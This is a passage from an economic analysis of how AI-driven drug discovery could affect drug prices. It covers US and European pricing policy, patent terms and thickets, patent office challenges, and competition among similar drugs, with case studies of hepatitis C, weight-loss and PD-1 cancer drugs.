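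List prices have moved less steadily. The median was $180,000 in 2021, according to Beasley (2025). Reuters' *US prices for new drugs fell in 2025* (2026) reports that it reached more than $370,000 in 2024 and then fell to $216,000 in 2025, in a sample of 42 drugs. Experts told Reuters that the median fell because there were fewer gene therapies and more pills, not because pricing changed. The 2025 medians from Reuters and ICER are only loosely comparable because they cover different drugs; for the same drug, the list price can't normally be lower than the net price. In a single sample from 2022 to 2024, ICER found that list prices rose by 24% and net prices by 51%, so the discounts on new drugs shrank.

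Companies developed nearly all of these drugs before current AI tools existed, so the data can't show how AI will affect prices. They do show that sellers of new drugs face little pressure to charge less.

ICER also compares prices with benefits, using as its benchmark the price at which a drug costs $100,000 to $150,000 for each additional year of healthy life. Two-thirds of the 26 drugs it had reviewed cost more than that at launch. How far a drug's price exceeds the benchmark has little to do with how high the price is. To meet the benchmark, Casgevy, a gene therapy with a net price of $2.2 million, would need a discount of 7% to 39%, while Brinsupri, a lung drug at $68,897 a year, would need about 95%.

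This matters for the entry argument because a new drug leaves payers worse off until copies arrive if insurers pay more than it is worth, as in Durvasula and Ouellette's hypothetical case. High prices also keep patients from getting new drugs even when they have insurance. ICER found that patients filled only 36% of prescriptions for newly launched outpatient drugs within 30 days, and 20% in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. The most common reason for not filling a prescription was that the insurer did not cover the drug. PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade group, calls ICER's method flawed and says that drug prices in general have been flat or falling for years (Bettelheim 2026, *High drug launch prices stress health system, report says*). That may be true of the average prescription, since most are for generics, but new drugs can still be expensive.

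### How buyers push back

A large buyer can refuse to pay the monopoly price. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the largest buyer in the United States, negotiate the prices of the drugs it spends the most on, if they have no generic or biosimilar. A negotiated price can take effect about nine years after approval for a small-molecule drug and about thirteen years after approval for a biological drug. A company that refuses to take part has to pay a heavy tax or withdraw its products from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

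Medicare has had negotiated prices for ten drugs since January 2026 and will have them for another 15 from January 2027 (Robinson, *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs*, 2026). KFF's *Understanding the Trump Administration's Negotiated Drug Prices for Medicare* (2025) puts the saving for the second group at 44% of net spending. The third round ended in November 2026 and set prices for 13 drugs from 2028. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* that these prices would have saved $9.2 billion in 2025, or 45% of net spending. The saving falls to $5.5 billion, or 33%, if the calculation includes a discount that manufacturers already have to pay under another programme.

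The cuts from the gross price are larger, but gross prices don't subtract rebates. The diabetes drug Trulicity goes from $965 to $150 a month, and the HIV drug Biktarvy from $4,141 to $2,600. Gilead, which makes Biktarvy, expects to lose about $1.5 billion in sales. The agency raised its offers during the talks and the companies lowered theirs. The two sides agreed on prices for nine of the drugs, in five cases at the company's own revised figure. The other four companies accepted a final written offer. Two more drugs, Xeljanz and Xolair, left the programme because copies had reached the market.

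In the running example, a 45% cut would lower the price from 55 to about 30. If it applied to every buyer from the end of year nine, the company would lose about 3,100 over the remaining five years of its monopoly, and consumers would gain about 7,200. Consumers gain more than the company loses because 25 more people a year can afford the drug. With research costing 10,000, the company's rent would still be about 15,200, far above the 8,350 it earned before AI. A biological drug with the same fourteen-year monopoly would face the lower price for just one year. Real effects are smaller because Medicare is only one buyer.

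One provision of the Act could pass on savings in research, because it tells the agency to consider, among other things, what a company spent on research and how much of that it has earned back. A drug that AI helped to find cheaply could therefore get a lower price after nine years. But the negotiators also weigh the drug's benefits and its alternatives, and they don't publish a formula showing how much research spending counts.

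Companies can respond to Medicare price negotiation by raising launch prices, and ICER suggests that some may already be doing so to earn as much as possible before Medicare can negotiate. That would move part of the cost onto patients and insurers in those early years.

The Trump administration has also made "most-favoured-nation" deals, which tie US prices to those in other rich countries. Pfizer signed the first in September 2025, and 26 companies had signed by the end of August 2026 (Semuels 2026, *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices*). The deals mainly lower what Medicaid pays, and they extend to all 50 states' programmes, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The latest nine also commit companies to link the launch prices of future drugs to prices abroad, and in return the companies expect to avoid tariffs and new Medicare pricing schemes (Bettelheim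 2026, *Nine more drugmakers cut pricing deals with Trump*).

A research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* estimated that the first 17 deals would save Medicaid $8.6 billion a year. Thomas Hwang, who worked on that estimate, expects the savings to fade because companies will raise prices elsewhere. Semuels also reports Luca Maini's finding that when European governments tie their drug prices to those in other countries, companies launch drugs later in some poorer countries to avoid matching the prices there.

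In the example, suppose a small country would buy seven treatments a year at a price of 40, which would bring the company 210. If selling there forced the US price down from 55 to 40, the company would lose 225 a year in the United States, so it would do better not to sell the drug in the small country. The terms of the deals are confidential, and the consumer group Public Citizen says there is no evidence that companies have lowered their launch prices as promised.

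European countries usually bargain from the start, based on what a drug adds to existing treatment. France's agency scores each new drug from 1 (major improvement) to 5 (no improvement). In Germany, a company can set its own price for six months, after which insurers negotiate a price that reflects the added benefit. England's assessment body, NICE, long used a limit of about £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life. Under a deal with the United States, the United Kingdom raised that range to £25,000 to £35,000.

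This approach, called value-based pricing, keeps payers from spending more than a drug is worth. It doesn't pass on the savings from cheaper research, because a drug that AI found at half the cost brings patients the same benefit and so gets the same price. If the price equalled the full benefit, the company would keep the entire surplus until copies arrived. The further below that payers set the limit, the more of the surplus they keep.

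### Whether lower prices would cost new drugs

The industry's main objection to lower prices is that they would reduce research. This follows from the same model as the entry argument, in which a company that expects to earn less drops some projects. Wouters and colleagues, who found no link between research spending and price, note that several simulation studies support the objection. The disagreement is about how much research would be lost.

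The US Congressional Budget Office expects the Inflation Reduction Act to prevent about 13 of the 1,300 new drugs otherwise expected over thirty years, or 1%. Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie of the University of Chicago (2021) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would prevent 135 by 2039. They assumed that the bill would cut the industry's revenue by 12%, and that each 1% of lost revenue would cut research spending by about 1.5%. If drug development responds to revenue as Dubois and colleagues found, a 12% loss of revenue would cut the number of new drugs by about 3%.

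The objection is weaker for Medicare's programme than for a general price cut. Medicare selects the drugs it spends the most on, and companies would usually have developed these even for much less profit. The half-size drug would be a less likely target. But companies do not know in advance which drugs will sell well, and the few big successes pay for many failures, so lower profits on the successes make the average project less attractive.

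Having fewer new drugs also matters less if the missing ones would have been little better than existing treatments. Wouters and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether those drugs would have been real improvements, and that 29% of US patients already go without some of their medicines because of cost.

Cheaper research changes this trade-off because a government can lower prices without losing any drugs that companies would have developed at the old research cost. In the example, if research costs 10,000 instead of 20,000, a price of about 28 throughout the monopoly would leave the company with the same 8,350 in rent as before, and the drug's users would gain about 21,800. But the half-size drug would then earn only 9,175, which is less than its research cost, so no company would develop it.

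Consumers do better with the lower price unless halving research costs would otherwise bring more than about 55 new half-size drugs for every 100 existing ones. The estimate by Dubois and colleagues implies 17, while a response in proportion to revenue implies 100. Discounting favours the lower price, because its benefits come during the monopoly and most of a new drug's benefits come after the monopoly ends.

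## How long a drug's monopoly lasts, and what patent thickets add

Buyers get most of their gains from a new drug after copies arrive, so the date of the first copy matters a great deal to them. A patent's term runs from filing, while regulatory exclusivity runs from approval. AI that shortens development can therefore give a company more years of sales under patent, but it does not change the length of the exclusivity period.

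### Exclusivity periods and patent extensions

US regulatory exclusivity lasts five years for a new chemical drug, seven for a rare-disease drug and, under a 2010 law, twelve for a biological drug. A company can add six months by testing its drug in children. A generic maker that disputes a patent on a new chemical drug may apply for approval after four years instead of five. But if the original company sues within 45 days, the FDA normally has to wait up to thirty months before approving the generic, so even a doubtful patent can delay competition.

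The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created the modern US market for generics and the patent term restoration programme, which lets a company extend one patent per drug. The extension equals half the time the drug spent in human trials plus all the time the regulator spent reviewing it, counting only time after the patent was granted. It cannot exceed five years or run past fourteen years after the drug's approval. Johnson & Johnson's *America's intellectual property system* (2025) reports that drugs that got their first generic between 2017 and 2019 had spent an average of around fourteen years on the market under patent.

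The European Union has similar rules. A supplementary certificate can extend a drug's patent by up to five years, and patent and certificate together can last at most fifteen years from the first approval in the EU. Regulatory protection has lasted ten years, or eleven if the company adds an important new use early. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a reform that cuts the standard period to nine years. Copiers cannot rely on the original trial data for the first eight years and cannot sell until the ninth year ends. Companies can extend the protection to as many as eleven years, for example by treating a disease that existing drugs leave largely untreated. A drug approved within fifteen years of its patent filing usually has at least ten years of patent and certificate left, so the shorter period matters mainly for drugs that were approved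 later than that or have weak patents.

India differs most in which patents it grants. Its law allows a patent on a new form of a known substance only if the new form works better, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a new form of a medicine must therefore treat patients better. On that basis it refused Novartis a patent on a crystalline form of the leukaemia drug Glivec. US law has no such test. Durvasula and Ouellette cite court decisions under which an invention can be patented even if it is demonstrably worse than what already exists.

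### What a faster approval is worth

A drug that wins US approval twelve years after its patent is filed has eight years of patent left, or thirteen with the full five-year extension. If AI brings approval forward to year nine, eleven years are left, and the extension can add only three more because patent life after approval is capped at fourteen years. Saving three years of development therefore lengthens the monopoly by one year, from thirteen to fourteen.

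| Approval (years after filing) | Patent years left | With US extension | First copies (years after filing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 13 | 7 | 12 | 25 |
| 12 | 8 | 13 | 25 |
| 9 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

If a drug is approved after year 11 of its patent, the extension reaches its five-year limit and copies arrive in year 25, so each year saved in development adds a year of monopoly. If approval comes between years 6 and 11, the extension is capped so that the monopoly lasts fourteen years, and faster approval also makes copies arrive earlier. If approval comes before year 6, the patent still has more than fourteen years left and gets no extension. Copies then arrive in year 20, and each year saved again adds a year of monopoly.

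Each added year of monopoly in the running example still gives the seller 2,025 and costs buyers 3,037.5, but buyers also get the drug sooner. Suppose the drug stays useful until a fixed date, such as the arrival of a better treatment. Approval in year nine instead of year twelve gives buyers three more years of use. Those years are worth 12,150 to them at the price of copies, or 9,112.5 after subtracting the 3,037.5 they lose from the extra year of monopoly. The same calculation for other dates gives very different splits.

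| Approval moves | Monopoly (years) | Seller gains | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| from year 16 to 13 | 9 to 12 | 6,075 | 3,037.5 |
| from year 12 to 9 | 13 to 14 | 2,025 | 9,112.5 |
| from year 10 to 8 | 14 to 14 | 0 | 8,100 |
| from year 6 to 4 | 14 to 16 | 4,050 | 2,025 |

The result is less favourable to buyers if the drug is useful for a fixed thirty years after launch. Moving approval from year twelve to year nine then reduces their undiscounted surplus by 3,037.5, but they start to benefit three years sooner. At a 5% discount rate, the value of their surplus at the filing date rises by about 10% and that of the seller's profit by about 22%.

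For a biological drug approved late in its patent term, the twelve-year exclusivity period outlasts the patent. If approval moves from year 16 of the term to year 13, the monopoly still lasts twelve years but biosimilars arrive three years earlier, so buyers get nearly all of the benefit.

Most drugs are probably in the middle range of the table. On average, the first patent application comes 26 months before human trials. Trials and review take eight years in the cost model by Paul and colleagues, so approval comes about ten years after filing. For such a drug, faster trials would bring cheap copies to market earlier without lengthening the monopoly. The company would still benefit because it would earn its money sooner.

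Much of the time that AI has saved so far comes before the company files for a patent, so it doesn't extend the drug's patent protection. In the same model, a project takes 5.5 years to reach human trials, and more than three of those years pass before filing. Insilico's 18-month search for its lung drug, for example, would have brought the drug forward without adding much to its time under patent.

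Companies could lose some of this advantage if AI leads them to file earlier. They already have good reason to hurry, because anything made public before the filing date can make a drug unpatentable. Durvasula and Ouellette describe *In re Montgomery*, in which a court rejected a patent on using a drug to prevent stroke because someone had already published the plan for a trial of it, even though nobody yet knew whether the drug worked. Since 2007 US law has required companies to register most trials publicly, and challengers increasingly use these entries to invalidate later patents. If software makes it easy for several companies to find similar compounds, each will want to file as soon as it has a plausible one, and the twenty-year patent term will start sooner.

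### The bias against long trials

Because a patent's term starts at filing, the system favours drugs with short trials and leaves those that need long trials with the fewest years of sales under patent. Syed makes a related criticism, that the system protects knowledge of a compound directly but the expensive trial data only indirectly.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, used data on cancer trials to test whether this discourages research. A trial in patients with advanced cancer can show within months whether a drug prolongs life, but a trial for early cancer or prevention can take many years because most participants survive for a long time. They found that companies ran fewer trials for the kinds and stages of cancer in which patients live longer, and that the pattern was stronger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones.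 All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer had relied on publicly funded trials or on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that regulators accept in place of survival.

They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. This estimate depends on many assumptions. Patients with early cancers also differ in other ways, for instance because surgery cures many of them. And impatient investors would avoid long projects even if patents started at approval, so patent timing may not be the whole explanation. The comparison with publicly funded trials makes a purely medical explanation less likely, though, since the diseases are the same whoever funds the trials.

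AI could reduce this bias if it shortens long trials, for example by identifying an early measurement that reliably predicts survival. In the running example, a drug approved in year 16 brings in 18,225 over nine years of monopoly. If its research costs 20,000, no company will develop it. If it were approved in year 13, it would bring in 24,300 over twelve years, and the project would go ahead. Patients would be better served by these extra years of monopoly, which help make the drug worth developing, than by one more year on a drug that would have been developed anyway.

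Durvasula and Ouellette did not find that companies make up for long trials by taking out more patents. Drugs that took longer to reach the market had slightly more patents, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

### More patents, but no longer monopolies

The discussion so far has assumed one patent per drug, which was typical in 1990. Durvasula and Ouellette found that the median new small-molecule drug in the United States that year had one patent with 15 claims, the numbered statements that define what rivals may not do. By 2014 the median was seven patents with 141 claims. Many of the additional ones are secondary patents on a formulation, dose or use. Critics call the collection a thicket when the patents overlap so much that a rival has to challenge or avoid each of them.

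The companies say that these patents protect real improvements. Johnson & Johnson cites a glaucoma treatment reformulated to cause less redness, and an antibiotic for adults made available to children as a dissolving tablet. It also says that nearly 65% of cancer drugs gain another approved use after their first. Developing new formulations and uses requires trials, and a company may not pay for them if a copy can immediately take the sales.

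Durvasula and Ouellette's study of 780 drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014 offers little support for the idea that drugs with more patents are better. The number of patents had no relation to the rating that French regulators gave a drug, though the ratings cover fewer than half of the drugs. Drugs with more patents had slightly more trials after approval, about 4% more for each patent, but the patents may have followed from the trials. They also had more approvals for changes such as a tablet in place of a capsule. The link was not statistically significant for new uses and new groups of patients, which usually matter more to health. These measures are rough, and they don't show that any given patent is worthless.

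Although the number of patents per drug grew sevenfold, actual market exclusivity stayed about the same throughout the period, mainly because generic makers went to court more often. Durvasula and Ouellette describe the result as an arms race. US law gives the first generic maker to challenge a drug's patents 180 days in which no other generic may enter. Generic makers challenged the patents on 22% of the drugs that the FDA approved in 1985–87 and 55% of those approved in 2000–02.

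Their example is Esbriet, a drug for the same lung disease that Insilico is trying to treat. The FDA approved it in 2014. It eventually had twenty patents that would have kept generics off the market for almost nineteen years, but a generic went on sale after eight.

Monopoly length varies widely around the stable average. Sixty drugs, about 8% of the sample, had more than twenty years without a generic, and 121, about 16%, had fewer than seven. A company planning its research, or a health service planning its budget, cannot tell in advance which group a drug will belong to. When more than $25 million is at stake in a patent lawsuit, each side spends an average of $6.1 million through trial and appeal, and companies were filing almost 300 such cases a year by the mid-2010s. This litigation takes $2 billion to $4 billion a year out of the surplus from drugs without funding treatment or research.

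Owners also let nearly half of the patents on the FDA's list lapse early. Keeping a US patent in force for its full term costs a large company $14,470 in fees, which is trivial for a drug with substantial sales. Durvasula and Ouellette conclude that many of the patents were never worth much on their own and served a strategic purpose. Some lapsed for simpler reasons, for example because the drug sold badly or generics had already arrived. A lapsed patent may still have delayed a rival for years before its owner stopped paying the fees.

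### Why the measures disagree

Durvasula and Ouellette report that a 2023 study by the legal scholar Robin Feldman found a much longer average monopoly, nineteen years, across 236 drugs on which Americans spend especially large amounts. In the running example, a monopoly of nineteen years instead of fourteen would cost buyers about 15,200.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Feldman measures nominal exclusivity, the time until a drug's last patent or exclusivity period expires on paper, even if a court strikes down the patents or the owner stops enforcing them. By that measure Esbriet had nearly nineteen years. Her drugs were also big sellers, which give their owners the most to gain from extra patents but also attract the most challengers. Work by Scott Hemphill and Bhaven Sampat, which Durvasula and Ouellette cite, found that actual exclusivity was roughly stable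 for drugs at all levels of sales.

Durvasula and Ouellette's measure can err in the other direction, because it stops when the FDA approves a generic, and the maker may wait years before selling it. The FDA approved a generic of Esbriet in 2019, but sales began only in 2022, so the monopoly lasted eight years rather than the five the measure would count. If such delays became more common between 1985 and 2014, actual monopolies could have grown longer while the measure stayed flat. The study also leaves out biological drugs, whose makers do not have to list patents in the same way.

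AbbVie's biological drug Humira, which treats rheumatoid arthritis and other immune diseases, faced no copies in the US until six years after its main patent expired. The FDA approved Humira on December 31, 2002, and the patent expired on December 31, 2016, the latest date a patent extension allowed. The FDA had already approved a biosimilar, a close copy of a biological drug, that September. But AbbVie held 132 patents, according to a federal appeals court, and used them to sue the companies that planned to sell biosimilars. The companies settled, and the first US biosimilar went on sale in January 2023. In Europe, where the settlements let the companies start selling earlier, biosimilars had been on sale since October 2018.

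Humira's US monopoly lasted less than fourteen years if measured to the first approval of a copy, and twenty if measured to the first sale of one. The difference was worth a great deal, since Humira brought AbbVie about $18.6 billion in the United States in 2022 alone. In the running example, six more years of monopoly would give the seller 12,150 and cost buyers 18,225. Purchasers of Humira sued AbbVie under competition law and lost. In 2022 the appeals court found nothing unlawful in holding many patents.

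Few drugs earn enough to justify a defence like Humira's, but those that do account for a large part of what patients and payers spend on drugs. An average that gives a drug with $20 million in sales the same weight as one with $20 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much money a thicket can transfer to the patent holder.

### Challenges at the patent office

A company that wants to sell a copy can also challenge a patent at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which grants patents. A 2011 law created inter partes review, which was meant to be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. A panel of the office's judges checks the patent against earlier patents and publications. The challenger has to show only that the patent is more likely invalid than not, whereas a court starts by presuming that it is valid.

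Since early 2025 the office has made these reviews much harder to get. Coke Morgan Stewart, its acting director at the time, explains the reasoning in *IP at a Crossroads* (2026), a speech on the website of a group that favours strong patents. The law bars the director from opening a review in some circumstances but never requires the director to open one. Under Stewart and her successor, John Squires, the office began to refuse challenges for reasons unrelated to their merits. One such reason is "settled expectations", the idea that owners and investors have relied on a patent for years and should be able to keep doing so.

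In *Magnolia v. Kurin*, a binding decision of May 2026, the USPTO (2026) explains how the director uses this discretion. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the considerations that still matter after the decision include overlap with a court case, settled expectations, a mistake by the original examiner, and whether a party is a small business or manufactures in the United States.

Filings fell sharply at the end of 2025, according to Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups*. Squires and Duffy (2026) state in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* that the director refused about 60% of petitions on discretionary grounds in June 2025 and 15% in September 2026. That drop overstates how much more open the office has become, because challengers had learned which petitions were hopeless and stopped filing them. Since 16 November 2026, panels of judges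 have again decided whether a challenge is strong enough to proceed, but only for petitions that the director has let through.

The office has proposed going further. Under the USPTO's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025), it would refuse a review in three situations, as Crouch (2025) summarises in *All Quiet on the PTAB Front*:

- another proceeding has already found the disputed claims valid;
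- a parallel lawsuit will probably decide the question first;
- the challenger won't give up the right to argue elsewhere that the invention was already known or obvious.

The proposal was still not final in October 2026, a year after its publication, when the Innovation Alliance pressed the administration to finish it (McDermott 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*). Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* reports that a White House agency has held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents.

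In defense of the plan, the USPTO reports that about 54% of all petitions so far have been one of several against the same patent, and that more than 80% of reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the challenger also disputes the patent. It also gives the example of a patent with a 70% chance of surviving one fresh review, which has less than a 50% chance of surviving two, so an owner can lose a sound patent because rivals keep challenging it.

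The USPTO's example omits the case of a drug with many patents, where the same arithmetic works against the rival. A generic maker with a 70% chance of defeating any single patent has only an 8% chance of defeating seven, if the outcomes are independent. Limits on repeated challenges therefore protect patent thickets as well as the owner of one good patent.

The direct effect on drugs may be modest, because the USPTO notes that large technology companies use the reviews most. Generic makers can already challenge patents in court, where the original company usually sues them, and that lawsuit could itself become a ground for refusing a review. Challengers have turned to ex parte reexamination, in which an examiner looks at the patent again. Stewart says it is sometimes faster than a review. However, the challenger has little part in the argument and the owner can rewrite the claims, so a patent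 may survive in a narrower form.

### What AI does for each side

Drafting a patent has always cost little compared with litigating one. Durvasula and Ouellette quote an estimate of $60,000 for the lifetime cost of a US patent owned by a small company, about 1% of what one side spends on a typical lawsuit over a valuable drug. AI could lower the cost of drafting further. Probably more important, it could suggest hundreds of new formulations, doses and combinations, each of which might be patented. AI also makes it cheaper for challengers to search old papers, patents and trial registrations for evidence that a claim was not new, a task much like Claude's review of Enveda's manufacturing documents.

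The balance may shift even if work gets cheaper for both sides. Suppose a generic maker spends $6.1 million on a lawsuit and has to defeat every patent on the drug. The table shows its chance of success and how much profit it would have to expect from early entry to justify the lawsuit.

| | 3 patents | 7 patents | 14 patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance against each patent | 34%, $18 million | 8%, $74 million | 0.7%, $900 million |
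| Same, with the lawsuit at half the cost | 34%, $9 million | 8%, $37 million | 0.7%, $450 million |
| 90% chance against each patent, full cost | 73%, $8 million | 48%, $13 million | 23%, $27 million |

Halving the cost of the lawsuit halves the profit a generic maker needs to justify a challenge. But if AI also helps the original company double its patents from seven to fourteen, the required profit rises sixfold even after that saving, from $74 million to $450 million. Better arguments against each patent help the challenger far more than a cheaper lawsuit. A generic maker with a 90% chance of defeating each of fourteen patents is more likely to defeat them all than one with a 70% chance against each of seven.

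The model overstates how much extra patents protect a drug. It implies that a challenger's chances should have fallen from 70% to 8% as the number of patents rose from one to seven. Monopolies would then have grown much longer, which Durvasula and Ouellette did not find. Related patents tend to be invalidated together, since the same earlier publication may invalidate several of them. A generic maker can also design its product to avoid a patent on, say, a coating. Secondary patents are also weaker than the patent on the drug itself. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, whom Durvasula and Ouellette cite, conclude that the patent office would probably have rejected many secondary patents if it had spent more on examining them.

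That last finding suggests that patent examiners could use a good AI search tool to find the decisive publication before a patent is granted, avoiding a lawsuit. But a flood of AI-written applications would leave examiners less time for each one. Durvasula and Ouellette's patent data end with drugs from 2014, so they can't show which effect is larger.

US policy currently limits inter partes review, one of the places where better searches would help challengers most. These reviews consider only earlier patents and publications, which AI can search well, and they usually cost less than a trial. If the patent office refuses a review, the generic maker can still use the same findings in court, but it needs stronger proof there and pays more. AI would then mainly increase the number of challenges to drugs with modest sales, for which a lawsuit was previously too expensive, because the best-selling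 drugs already attract challengers.

A strong challenge doesn't always lower prices either, because the two companies can settle. Sellers earn almost nothing under full competition, so both companies do better by delaying the generic and sharing the monopoly profit. Hemphill and Sampat found that lawsuits over secondary patents were more likely than others to end in a win for the generic maker or in a payment to stay off the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can violate competition law. Companies can still settle on an entry date without an obvious payment, as AbbVie did with Humira. When AI strengthens a challenger's case, buyers gain only if the agreed entry date is earlier, and the challenger gets the rest of the benefit.

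## Competition from similar drugs

A generic maker has to defeat a drug's patents or wait for them to expire. A company with a different molecule often needs to do neither, because a patent covers a molecule or a set of claims, not a disease. Once one drug shows that blocking a certain protein helps patients, other companies can look for their own molecules that block it and sell these follow-on drugs while the first is still under patent. If AI makes molecules quicker and cheaper to design, follow-on drugs should arrive sooner, and prices could fall without any change in the law.

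A follow-on drug, unlike a generic, contains a new molecule, usually with its own patents, and its maker has to run all the trials. Rivals can develop such drugs more easily when the first company's patent claims are narrow, so they benefit from *Amgen v. Sanofi*, the 2023 US Supreme Court ruling against very broad antibody claims.

### What a rival does to the price

In the running example, a monopolist charges 55 and earns 2,025 a year. Suppose another company launches an equally good drug. In a common model, each company chooses how many treatments to sell, given what the other sells. If the rival sells 30, the original company's profit from selling Q treatments is (60 − Q) × Q, which is largest when it also sells 30. The rival faces the same calculation, so neither has a reason to change. Together they sell 60 treatments at a price of 40, and each earns 900 a year. Consumer surplus rises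 from 1,012.5 to 1,800 a year.

The table covers the fourteen years before copies of the original drug arrive.

| | Rival after 10 years | Rival after 5 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original company's profit | 23,850 | 18,225 | −5,625 |
| Rival's profit | 3,600 | 8,100 | +4,500 |
| Consumer surplus | 17,325 | 21,262.5 | +3,937.5 |
| Deadweight loss | 11,925 | 9,112.5 | −2,812.5 |

Buyers gain about 3,940 when the rival comes five years earlier, but the original company loses more than that, mostly to the rival. The result also assumes that the companies compete by choosing quantities. If they undercut each other on price instead, the price would fall to 10 and neither would recover its research costs. If they matched each other's prices, the price could stay at 55.

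The price cut in the example is 27%, and estimates from real markets are similar. Baid, in *Does Brand-to-Brand Competition Reduce Prices of Prescription Drugs?*, compared 244 US markets between 2010 and 2024 and found that net prices of existing drugs were 15% to 29% lower in the more competitive markets, while list prices rarely changed. A *Health Affairs* study followed 12 drug classes that gained a new competitor. Casey (2023), in *New Research Shows Some Net Drug Prices Drop When Competition Heats Up*, reports that private insurance plans spent 18.5% less on the existing drugs over the next three years than they otherwise would have, saving $10.4 billion before counting what they spent on the new drugs. The savings appeared for 10 of the 12 drugs, according to *New Health Affairs Study* (2023) by AHIP, the insurers' trade group.

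Baid also scored drugs on how the body absorbs, breaks down and tolerates them. A rival with a clearly better score could lower an existing drug's net price by 39%. AI design tools are meant to improve these properties, so they may strengthen competition by improving follow-on drugs as well as speeding up their development.

The savings from competition between similar drugs go first to insurers, because companies compete mainly through rebates. Many patients pay a percentage of the list price, which rebates don't lower. *Association of Drug Rebates and Competition With Out-of-Pocket Coinsurance* covers Medicare patients from 2014 to 2018. The share of a drug's cost after rebates that they paid themselves grew 50% faster for drugs with branded competitors than for drugs with no competition.

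### Hepatitis C

In 2013 Gilead launched Sovaldi, which cures most people with the liver infection hepatitis C, at $84,000 for a 12-week course. Its successor, Harvoni, followed in 2014 at $94,500. US public programmes spent at least $5.2 billion on the two drugs that year before rebates, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

AbbVie launched Viekira Pak, a rival to Gilead's Harvoni, at the end of 2014. Its list price was roughly the same as Harvoni's, according to Healio (2017), although it was less convenient to take. The two companies competed through rebates instead. Quartz's *Prices for the miracle drugs that cure Hepatitis C are collapsing* reports that Gilead expected its average US discount to reach 46% in 2015, double the previous year's, as both sought exclusive deals. Later rivals had lower list prices than Harvoni's $1,125 a day. Merck's Zepatier launched at $650 a day in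 2016, and AbbVie's Mavyret at $471 in 2017.

In *Analysis of prescription drugs for the treatment of hepatitis C*, Silseth and Shaw (2021) estimate that the average net price of these drugs fell 78%, from $899 a day in the third quarter of 2014 to $201 in mid-2020, when a course cost about $11,500 to $17,000. Gilead commissioned the analysis, and the net prices are estimates because rebates are confidential. But the fall is too large to be an artefact of the method, and it happened while the original drugs were still under patent.

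### Weight-loss drugs

Weight-loss drugs became much cheaper with only two main sellers. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss, and Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Both drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In early 2024 an uninsured patient could pay more than $1,000 a month. Novo later charged patients paying out of pocket $499 a month for Wegovy from March 2025, $349 from November, and $149 to $299 for a Wegovy pill from January 2026 (Close Concerns' *Novo Nordisk will lower list prices of Ozempic, Wegovy, and Rybelsus*). Lilly cut the price of Zepbound vials by $50 to $100 a month soon after Novo's November cut (Close Concerns' *Lilly lowers the price of Zepbound single-dose vials by $50-$100 per month*). Wainer's *The Weight-Loss Price Wars Are Breaking Big Pharma's Business Model* cites an analyst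 who could find no comparable price fall in the industry's history.

Competition between the two companies was only part of the cause. Medicare, Medicaid and people who buy through the government's TrumpRx site pay about $245 to $350 a month under deals with the US government, according to Drug Discovery and Development. In February 2026 Novo forecast that its sales would fall by 5% to 13% that year, and blamed those deals, expiring patents in some countries and growing competition (Gulf News' *Anti-obesity drugs Ozempic, Wegovy costs plunge, makers rethink outlook*). Cheaper copycat versions had also taken sales.

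List prices are now falling too. Novo will cut Wegovy's from about $1,350 a month to $675 in January 2027, but it expects no change in the net price, according to Axios' *Novo Nordisk cuts sticker price of weight-loss drugs* (2026). The pharmacy group CVS calculated in November 2026 that these drugs would save employers money in the long term at $350 a month or less. Many employers presumably still pay more than that. CVS's chief medical officer hopes the finding will push prices down to "something rational", as quoted in Pifer Parduhn's *CVS white paper aims to pressure drugmakers to lower GLP-1 prices* (2026).

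Both companies have kept earning well because they sell much more. In the third quarter of 2026, Lilly's sales volume across all its drugs rose 53% from a year earlier while its realised prices fell 15%, according to 金融界's *礼来(LLY.US)Q3业绩超预期* (2026). Novo's adjusted operating profit rose 27%, according to trend.at's *Wegovy-Nachfrage treibt Novo Nordisk Gewinn an* (2026), and the company now expects sales for the year to be within 2% of last year's. In the example, cutting the price from 55 to 40 brings in only a third more buyers, so the two companies together earn less than the monopolist did. Demand for weight-loss drugs grew more than that, helped by Medicare, which began covering them in July 2026.

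### PD-1 cancer drugs

PD-1 is a protein on immune cells that tumours use to switch those cells off. Between 2014 and 2018 the FDA approved six drugs that block PD-1 or its partner PD-L1. In the running example, if six companies sold equivalent drugs and each chose how much to produce, the price would be about 23, or 58% below the monopoly price.

The actual decline was much smaller. Paul, Mitchell and colleagues used Medicare's payment limits, which follow average sales prices, in *Trends in prices of checkpoint inhibitors in the US, 2016-2023*. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a month of nivolumab fell from $15,814 in early 2016 to $14,604 in late 2023, or 1% a year. Across the six drugs, the decline ranged from 0.7% to 4.8% a year. Three of the drugs sold for 3% to 20% less than the others, so buyers had cheaper options, but the researchers attribute the decline mainly to high general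 inflation after 2020.

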